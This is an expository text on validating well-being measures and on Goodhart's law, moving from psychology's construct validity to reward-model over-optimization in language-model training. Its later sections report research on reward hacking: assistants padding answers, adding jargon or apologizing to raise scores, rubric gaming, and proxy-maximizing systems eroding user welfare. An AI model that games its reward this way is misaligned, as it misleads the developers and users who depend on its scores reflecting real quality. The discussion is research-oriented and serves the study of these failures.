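If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, their choices and reports would differ only when they predicted wrongly. In 2012 Benjamin, Heffetz and co-authors tested whether people choose this way by asking them which of two hypothetical options they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed six.

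The two answers agreed about 83% of the time. The disagreements were systematic, so random error can't explain all of them. Some people said they would take the better-paid job even though they expected to be happier with more sleep. The effects people expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain their choices, even after accounting for their own expected happiness.

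Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so the researchers next surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts, a decision that would affect years of their lives. They compared these rankings with how the students expected each post to affect their well-being. The rankings and the expected well-being implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige and location. Expected life satisfaction and expected position on the ladder came closer to the students' choices than expected happiness did.

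This has different implications for welfare under different theories. For a hedonist, a student who picks a prestigious post that she expects to enjoy less is either making a mistake or giving up some welfare for another goal. For a desire theorist, she may be doing what is best for her, and the happiness question leaves out part of what she wants. Someone who chooses a job for their family's sake may be acting from what Sen called commitment, in which case the choice isn't a guide to their own welfare.

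The Treasury accepts evidence that people are often wrong about what will make them happy, and gives this as a reason to use their reports after the event instead of what they say they would pay. This argument is strongest when people have little experience of the options, and weaker when they know what they are giving up, as many tired people in well-paid jobs do.

Benjamin, Heffetz and co-authors have proposed a way to combine reports with preferences. They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that improved some aspects at the expense of others. They then used the choices to estimate how much each aspect matters. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, as did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. This method could supply the weights that an objective list needs from people's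 own choices, rather than from the judgment of a philosopher or a product team. But people still have to report how much of each aspect they have, so every item on the list is affected by unequal steps between points on the scale and by differences in how people use it.

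## Testing whether a measure tracks well-being

Psychologists' main answer to the failure of operational definitions was construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what researchers should find out about a test before publishing it. Some tests are easy to check. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks only needs the score to predict how well they will work. But a psychologist who checks an anxiety test against psychiatrists' ratings also needs some way to check the ratings.

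Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the construct as part of a theory. They called the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe a nomological network. Each law predicts something about the scores, and the more varied the predictions that come true, the stronger the grounds for saying that the test measures the construct. In their hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who live with them, and patients diagnosed with anxiety should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. In the example they don't, so anxiety is the better explanation.

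This approach answers several of the objections to Bridgman. Two procedures measure the same thing if a well-supported theory connects both to the same quantity, so physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, even though no single procedure works for both. Researchers can also improve on the standard they started with. Psychologists first took Alfred Binet's intelligence test seriously because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, they would trust an IQ of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid. Overruling the teachers is reasonable only if other evidence for the test has built up in the meantime.

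People also have to accept roughly the same network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what welfare is, so they may likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about a welfare measure.

Validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, and the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorts the evidence into six kinds:

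- content: whether the questions cover the whole construct
- substantive: whether people arrive at their answers in the way the theory supposes
- structural: whether the scoring reflects how the parts of the construct fit together
- generalizability: whether the interpretation holds for other groups, settings and tasks
- external: whether scores relate to other measures as expected
- consequential: what happens when people act on the scores

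A measure can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by including something outside it, and Messick thinks every measure does both to some extent.

### Testing a "time well spent" survey

Suppose a video platform asks people at the end of an evening's viewing to rate how well they spent their time, on a scale from 1 to 5. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company first has to state the construct it wants to measure. Suppose this is whether the viewer thinks, on reflection, that the evening's viewing was worth the time. This is much narrower than welfare, and a hedonist would care more about whether the viewer enjoyed the evening.

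The next step is to write down predictions before looking at any data. Answers in the app should agree with what the same people tell an interviewer the following day. The answers should correlate with enjoyment but remain distinguishable from it, since people sometimes enjoy an evening and regret it. They should correlate only weakly with overall life satisfaction. People who watched past a bedtime they had set for themselves should give lower answers.

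The company then measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from random error. One way to estimate it is to ask the same people again before anything relevant has changed. Say that reliability is 0.6 for the question in the app and 0.7 for the interview. Random errors make each set of scores more spread out, but if they are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to the tendency of the two sets to rise and fall together. The correlation between the scores is therefore weaker than the correlation between the things they measure:

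observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.8, the company will observe 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.65. Analysts can correct for this effect, called attenuation, by dividing the observed correlation by √(0.6 × 0.7). But the correction assumes that the errors are random. If polite people give generous answers both in the app and to the interviewer, their politeness raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

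### Separating the trait from the method

Two measures can agree because researchers used the same method for both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore recommend measuring several traits by several methods and correlating all the measures with one another. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait, and discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between measures of different traits. The table shows a good result for the platform, with reliabilities in brackets.

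| | App: well spent | App: enjoyment | App: life satisfaction | Interview: well spent | Interview: enjoyment | Interview: life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App: well spent | (0.60) | | | | | |
| App: enjoyment | 0.40 | (0.70) | | | | |
| App: life satisfaction | 0.25 | 0.22 | (0.75) | | | |
| Interview: well spent | **0.52** | 0.28 | 0.18 | (0.70) | | |
| Interview: enjoyment | 0.26 | **0.50** | 0.15 | 0.42 | (0.70) | |
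| Interview: life satisfaction | 0.17 | 0.16 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0.24 | (0.80) |

The figures in bold are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, they should be substantial, and each should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. For "well spent", 0.52 is well above 0.28, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.17. A stricter requirement is that each bold figure should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.40 and 0.42 for "well spent" and enjoyment. If it doesn't, the method affects the scores more than the trait does. The traits should also be related in the same pattern whatever the method. In every part of the table, the correlation is highest between "well spent" and enjoyment, lower between "well spent" and life satisfaction, and lowest between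 enjoyment and life satisfaction.

Real measures often do much worse. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably reporting how much they liked each other. In a 1937 study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst measured by an activity wheel correlated 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a second test. Hunger measured by the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box, a device similar to Tolman's grid. The wheel was therefore a better measure of how much each animal runs than of its hunger. Psychologists still use the method, and Marsh and his colleagues recently published an extended version of it.

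Now suppose the platform's results had come out differently:

| "Well spent" in the app, correlated with | Result that passes | Result that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Well spent" in the interview | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Enjoyment in the interview | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Enjoyment in the app | 0.40 | 0.63 |

In the failing result, answers to the app's question predict what people say the next day about their enjoyment better than what they say about whether the time was well spent. After correction for attenuation, the correlation with enjoyment in the app is 0.63 / 0.65, or about 0.97, so the two questions are almost interchangeable, and the company has a second measure of enjoyment under another name. The correlation with the interview is still positive, at 0.25, and with ten thousand users it would be highly statistically significant, so a team that looked only for convergent evidence could report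 that it had validated its survey.

The company might reply that its theory was wrong, and that people who enjoy an evening do consider it well spent. Cronbach and Meehl allow this reply, because a failed prediction may be the fault of the measure, the theory or the study. But anyone who revises the theory must then test it on new data. They think a developer who says "so much the worse for the theory" and stops there is on the way to delusion. Until someone finds out why the prediction failed, people should not use the test to make decisions.

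### Groups and outcomes

The bedtime prediction is a test of group differences. If people who watched past their own bedtime average 3.1 and others average 3.8, the survey passes. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes to the church on which church members and people who didn't go to church scored differently. They point out that too close a match would also be a bad sign, since some people go to church without much enthusiasm. Similarly, some late evenings are worth it, so a survey that only separated late viewers from early ones would measure nothing beyond when people stopped watching.

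The company also has to check that the answers mean the same thing in different groups. Suppose the correlation between the app survey and the interview is 0.52 for adults and 0.20 for teenagers. Teenagers may answer more carelessly, which would show up as low reliability. If their reliability is as high as the adults', they are probably reading the question differently, and the company has no basis for using the survey on teenagers.

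The most demanding test compares the survey with outcomes that matter in their own right. The company could ask randomly chosen users to stay off the platform for four weeks, then compare their sleep and life satisfaction with those of users who kept using it. If low scorers' evenings really weren't worth the time, those users should benefit more from the break than high scorers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gain in life satisfaction among low scorers, the trial would need about 700 of them in each arm, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. A large platform could easily afford this. However, one good result wouldn't permanently establish the survey's validity. Cronbach and Meehl ask for an estimate of how valid a measure is, which can often be given only as a range. For example, if a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with a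 laboratory task that requires creativity, they estimate that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation in its scores.

### Whether the tests are too easy to pass

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of construct validation but think well-being researchers apply it too permissively. The evidence for the Satisfaction with Life Scale includes a study of 53 elderly people in Illinois, whose scores correlated 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they were and how much they directed their own learning. Psychologists consider this correlation adequate, but nobody had a theory that implied 0.43 rather than 0.2 or 0.7, or that explained why self-directed learning should be the standard.

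Nearly everything in well-being research correlates with nearly everything else, so researchers can find a "plausible" pattern for almost any measure. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures that both correlate with things such as money, relationships and health, but one implies that relationships matter more than money and the other implies the opposite. Both could pass as valid, though at most one ranks the two correctly.

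In data from a global survey, life evaluations were more closely related to material prosperity, while reports of feelings were more closely related to whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on or had learned something new. Some researchers preferred life evaluations because these evaluations respond more to income, freedom and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a better measure should respond more to those things. If hedonism is true, the right conclusion may be that well-being doesn't depend much on them.

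Alexandrova and Haybron also criticize the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular questionnaire about mood. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to remove those that added little information. The remaining 20 include "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness, stress or peace of mind. The scale has good statistical properties, but no theory of welfare would justify that list. They propose that a measure should also have normative validity, meaning that it should reflect what makes the construct important. At the very least, it should count against a measure if what it measures is not important under any theory of well-being.

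This objection applies to the platform's survey even if it passes every test. The matrix can show that the question measures whether people think their time was well spent rather than how much they enjoyed it, but it can't show which of the two is closer to their welfare.

According to Alexandrova and Haybron, psychologists reply that building theories of well-being is worthwhile but that they have no training in it, and that it is safer to stay close to results that others can reproduce. This explains why they leave the theories to others, but someone still has to build them. Scientists also reply that happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing correlate well enough that researchers can choose between them for convenience. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* answers that the choice affects how important money appears to be, because Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton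 found that different aspects of subjective experience have different relationships with income. The scientists' reply still works for policies that move all the measures in the same direction, such as treating severe pain.

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the psychologist Schimmack agrees that validation is often poor but blames researchers for not following Cronbach and Meehl. He says few researchers use a nomological network to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He wants stricter tests of the same kind, which would help with measures A and B if researchers had to predict the size of each correlation in advance. But those predictions have to come from a theory of what well-being is and what affects it, so Schimmack's proposal makes Alexandrova and Haybron's demand for theory more pressing.

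### Well-being in a particular context

Alexandrova has also argued that no single theory of well-being needs to serve every purpose. A friend asking how someone's life is going and a social worker assessing a child can reasonably mean different things by well-being. Her theory of child well-being covers whether children are developing abilities they will need later and whether they can explore the world with curiosity and a sense of security. A narrower theory like this makes more definite predictions, which makes validation easier.

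She is more optimistic about validation than her criticisms might suggest. In 2017 she argued that construct validation can justify confidence in well-being scales. That argument is the main target of *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023). Lange and Grünbaum reply that it works only if empirical evidence can lead people to revise their theory of well-being. Many moral philosophers think it can't, because what is good for a person is an ethical question. For someone who holds this view, a scale's correlation with health and income is no reason to change their theory. They could still use validation to find out whether a scale measures pleasure, say, once they had decided on other grounds that pleasure is what matters.

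Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, argue that the right account of well-being may vary with the setting, and that designers have to ask which aspects matter for a service like Netflix. Theories tied to a context suit platforms in one respect, because a company might well agree with its users about what makes an evening of videos worthwhile without agreeing with them about the good life. But as with the questionnaire developed in Delft, scores from different settings aren't directly comparable. A company that runs a video service and a messaging service could validate a measure for each and still not know how much well-being on one to give up for well-being on the other.

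### Measures produced by machine learning

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these tests into machine learning with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that many systems rely on constructs nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They traced some of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms to a mismatch between the construct and the data used to measure it. They recommended checking such systems for reliability and for several kinds of validity, including convergent and discriminant validity.

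Language models have since made new measures easy to create. A platform could ask one to draft fifty definitions of "time well spent" and apply each to millions of comments. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, warn that researchers now have to choose among many plausible measures that may support different conclusions. They compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of versions of a statistical analysis and report the one they liked. They recommend using Cronbach and Meehl's network to choose among definitions and note that AI can also make the network's predictions easier to test, but a researcher still has to decide which definition fits the question.

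Dell and Rambachan distinguish whether a definition captures the concept from whether a procedure applies the definition accurately. YouTube tests only the procedure's accuracy when it checks its predicted star ratings against held-back answers.

Accuracy on held-back answers may not even establish what the model is measuring. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, describes two thermometers that each use a trained model to convert sensor readings into degrees. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but they disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. Engineers would conclude that at least one of them isn't measuring temperature properly. Low average error doesn't guarantee that a measurement is what Žliobaitė calls stable, meaning that every model the same training procedure could reasonably have produced gives approximately the same reading in every context where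 the quantity is the same.

A platform might train two models that predict survey answers equally well overall, but one rates long late-night videos half a point higher than the other. If few of the answers held back for testing concern such videos, the difference will barely affect average accuracy, but it could change what people see at midnight. The platform can look for such differences by training several models and comparing their predictions. Agreement is only limited evidence that the predictions are right, because models trained on the same answers can share the same mistake.

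Testing a language model on a full set of benchmark questions is expensive, so researchers estimate its score from a small subset. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that these estimates are unreliable for the best-performing models. A developer who uses them to find the best model may therefore miss it.

### Valid for the population as it is

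Shepard (2016) argues that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses of a test. Comparing two groups of viewers is one use of the "time well spent" survey, and training a system to maximize its scores is another. Every correlation in the example came from evenings before any system was trained to raise those scores.

Such correlations are weak evidence about rare cases. Suppose that evenings' scores and true worth both follow a bell curve and correlate 0.8. Now suppose that one evening in a thousand is replaced with a compulsive one that scores three standard deviations above average but whose true worth is three below. The correlation falls only to about 0.78, which no one running a validation study would treat as a warning. But more than 40% of the evenings that score at least three standard deviations above average are now compulsive, and a system that searches for the highest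 scores will choose from this group.

Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and improves their schoolwork, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores improve, it is a poor one. A platform can run a similar experiment by letting a system raise survey scores for some users and checking whether their interviews and sleep improve as well. But the result applies only to systems that optimize the scores about as strongly as the one tested. The evidence also arrives late because well-being changes slowly while optimization cycles are fast, as van der Maden and colleagues point out. By the time the company knows whether the first version helped people, it may be running a later one that leads users to spend their evenings in ways nobody in the validation study did.

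## What happens to an imperfect measure when it is maximized

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Both versions describe only what happens to the measure, and the thing people cared about sometimes keeps improving.

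*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. A search for high scores favours options whose scores are inflated by error. It may reach options unlike any that people tested the measure on. It may raise the score without improving welfare. Finally, other people may game the measure, as video makers do when they write misleading titles to attract clicks.

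### Selecting for error

Suppose a system picks the option with the highest proxy score from a large pool. Suppose also that proxy and welfare both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, a little above the 0.43 that psychologists considered adequate for the Satisfaction with Life Scale. An option that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy is then expected to be 0.5z standard deviations above average on welfare.

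The best of 10 options scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. The same options average about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 on welfare. Welfare keeps rising, but going from 0.8 to 1.6 takes searching 100 times as many options, and going from 1.6 to 2.4 takes searching 1,000 times as many again.

The highest scores overstate welfare. Suppose the proxy is welfare plus an independent error with three times the variance of welfare, which gives it a correlation of 0.5 with welfare. Measured in standard deviations of welfare, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options then scores 6.5, of which 1.6 is welfare and 4.9 is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated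 what the item is worth. A designer who knows the correlation can correct the overestimate by shrinking every score towards the average, but the same option still wins.

The measure also becomes less informative among the highest-scoring options. In the top 0.1%, its correlation with welfare is only about 0.15, yet the average welfare of those options is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation has largely collapsed, as Goodhart predicted, but nobody is worse off, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign Goodhart's law.

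### When huge errors are too common

This result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a bell curve, one more than six standard deviations above average is over a million times rarer than one more than three above. A very high score therefore usually combines a fairly large error with fairly high welfare. Errors can instead have a heavy tail, meaning that their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If they do and welfare doesn't, the most likely explanation of an enormous score is one enormous error, and the score is almost no evidence about welfare.

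Suppose that one option in 10,000 has a gross measurement error, unrelated to its welfare, that ranks it above every option without such an error. Suppose too that these errors differ so much in size that the option with the largest one ranks first, whatever the options are worth. Whenever the pool contains a gross error, the system in effect picks an option at random.

| Options searched | Chance that the pool contains a gross error | Welfare of the winner without gross errors | Welfare of the winner with them |
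|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 2.4 | 0.0 |

A validation study of 500 options would have a 95% chance of missing every gross error, and would find a correlation of about 0.5 in both cases.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for options whose true quality has an upper limit and whose errors are independent of it. With bell-curve errors, the chosen option's true quality approaches the limit as searching increases. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it rises to a plateau. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the average quality of a random option.

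It can also fall below that average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which maximizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm can result when errors are largest for the worst options, and Gui and colleagues show that in this situation even errors that follow a bell curve are enough to cause it. One of their simulated cases failed even though the proxy's rank accuracy was 83%. Watch time may have this fault, since the longest sessions may be the compulsive ones.

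Developers usually rely on a drift penalty to contain such errors, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that ordinary answers score about 0, but once in 10,000 answers an assistant gives a worthless one that scores 1,000. If training raises this rate to once in 100, the average score increases by 9.9, while the drift D increases by only 0.04. The change makes the assistant slightly worse, but the penalty does little to discourage it.

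Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked like bell curves. When they searched for text with extremely high scores, the best they found scored 2.24, against an ordinary average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to D while raising the average score by about 0.02. These results are good news for RLHF as developers practise it, though they cover only two fairly small models. The more reassuring proofs also require a reward model's errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that this is probably not true of real reward models.

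### Leaving the tested range

Bridgman warned against trusting a measure outside the range where people had checked it, and a system that maximizes the measure tends to push it outside that range. Suppose watching x hours of videos in an evening adds 4x − x² to a viewer's welfare. The benefit peaks at 4 after two hours and falls to 0 after four. If viewers currently watch between zero and two hours, evenly spread, the correlation between hours and welfare is 0.97. A system that maximizes hours and gets viewers to watch for five reduces the benefit to −5.

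The measurements here were correct, and every viewer in the data who watched longer was better off. Shrinking the scores would not help. The designer needs evidence from evenings when people watch for more than two hours, and there will be none until the system or an experimenter gets people to watch that long.

### Raising the score without its cause

A measure can also track welfare because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and an assistant can then raise its score by padding its answers.

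*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training had this effect. On 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only four. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the assistant kept apologizing until training collapsed. A system that deals with people can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them.

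A proxy that gives even a little credit to a means as though it were an end can lead to bad outcomes if the system can collect that credit repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies of this kind. For example, a dating service might value a lasting match at 100 points and give 5 points for each day of lively messaging, because messaging leads to matches. A year of messaging would earn 1,825 points, while a match would earn 100 and end the messaging, so the service would score highest by preventing matches.

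### What the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that contains no errors but covers only some of the things people care about. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. The system eventually pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow. The model also assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

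Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy eventually takes welfare below any given level u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among all possible states of the world with welfare of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Reducing an omitted attribute slightly in that state and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy raises the score further. Since no state with welfare of at least u has a higher score than the original, welfare in any higher-scoring state must be below u. A system that gets the proxy as high as possible will end up in such a state.

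Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses invented starting values.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and community well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
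|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak of total value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss stops when diversity reaches zero, because pushing it lower would free no more attention. The loss can be unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and free more resources as it falls.

The example also illustrates conditions that weaken the theorem's conclusion. At the start, moving a little attention to revenue or engagement adds seven times as much value as moving it to diversity or community well-being, so the proxy covers the attributes most worth increasing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near such a starting point, raising the proxy raises total value as long as the system doesn't waste resources. When total value peaks, all four attributes are equally worth increasing, and the designer should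 stop the system or change the proxy. If the designer does this often enough and the system changes the world slowly enough, total value can keep rising. If the system can also leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every increase in the proxy increases total value.

The assumption about shared resources is strong. A recommender that gets better at finding what someone wants may save that person time, leaving more time for friends and sleep. The theorem applies once the system has made all such improvements and can raise its score only by taking resources from something else.

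In some recent experiments, qualities left out of the measure declined as it was maximized. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical assistant trained against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. Three frontier models preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubrics, but models of the same class preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. The rubrics rewarded completeness more directly than they penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift.

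### Over-optimized reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this subject at OpenAI in 2022. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores gold. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy.

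They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured optimization by a distance d, the square root of the drift D. For best-of-n, D is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at about the best of 1,400 answers and returns to its starting level at about the best of 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

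Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the eventual decline in the gold score to answers outside the range on which they had trained the proxy, because selecting for normally distributed errors alone would never have made the score fall.

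The experiments used a model as the gold standard, so they leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what is good for them. For an assistant meant to improve people's welfare, this gap adds to the one the experiments measured.

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the pattern in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score kept climbing to 72%. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model helps, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds in simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

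But a decline is not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to its scores. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

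Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated which errors in a proxy matter most. They found that a proxy that grades the best answers in reverse order looks acceptable at first but fails as optimization increases. They also found that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, and misgrades the rest, comes close to the ideal result at moderate drift.

### The case for mild optimization

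Choosing by an imperfect measure can usually improve on choosing at random. If a system optimizes the measure weakly enough, a positive correlation with welfare is sufficient for an improvement, whatever the distribution of the errors.

To see why, suppose that a new version of a feed multiplies how often each video appears by 1 + 0.5z, where z is the video's proxy score in standard deviations from the average. Average videos appear as often as before, those two standard deviations above average appear twice as often, and those two below (assumed to be the lowest) disappear. Average welfare changes by 0.5 times the average of z × w, where w is a video's welfare in standard deviations from the average. The average of z × w is the correlation between proxy score and welfare. If it is 0.5, welfare rises by 0.25 standard deviations, even if some of the proxy's errors are enormous. This requires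 that the correlation hold across the whole feed, including rare videos that a small study might miss, and that viewers respond to each video as they did before.

*Correlated Proxies* proves a more general guarantee of this kind. The guaranteed improvement in the true reward depends on how well the proxy correlates with that reward and how far the system moves from its starting behaviour.

Tests on real reward models are fairly encouraging too. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In three of these, even the mild optimization of picking the higher-scoring of two answers did worse than picking at random.

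*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In its model, almost all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, and ruling out the bad ones would take an impractical amount of data. But the paper also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

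In the example with gross errors, a designer who searches 1,000 options gets 1.6 if there are no gross errors and 1.5 if there are. One who searches a million gets 2.4 if there are none and nothing if there are. The cautious designer therefore gives up 0.8 if there are no gross errors. The longer search does better on average only if the designer is at least 64% sure that there are none, and a validation study of 500 options can't provide much of that confidence.

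### Finding the limit before deployment

Gui and colleagues propose an audit for best-of-n selection. The auditor generates a pool of answers to each of many questions, ranks them by proxy score, and finds out how good each one really is. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected quality of the best of N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

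The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest ranks as N increases. At N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. V can start to fall only if Q does, so the auditor looks for a drop in quality at the top of the ranking, sets a cap on N using half the data, and checks the cap on the other half. In the six combinations with bad top answers, such caps raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a cap almost as well as the new statistic did, so developers shouldn't ignore it. But neither statistic justifies searching beyond the size of the tested pool, because a fault in the top 1 in 10,000 answers has almost no effect until the system searches thousands of options.

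The amount of preference data also limits how far a reward model can usefully be optimized. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that, with M comparisons and a permitted drift of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Allowing K to grow much faster than log M therefore adds risk with little prospect of benefit. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

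Developers can't find the limit by watching the training process alone. In *EvalStop* (2026), a method that stopped training when the loss levelled off caught only 38% of over-optimized runs and wrongly stopped a quarter of healthy ones. A method that used a separate evaluation of the results wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs.

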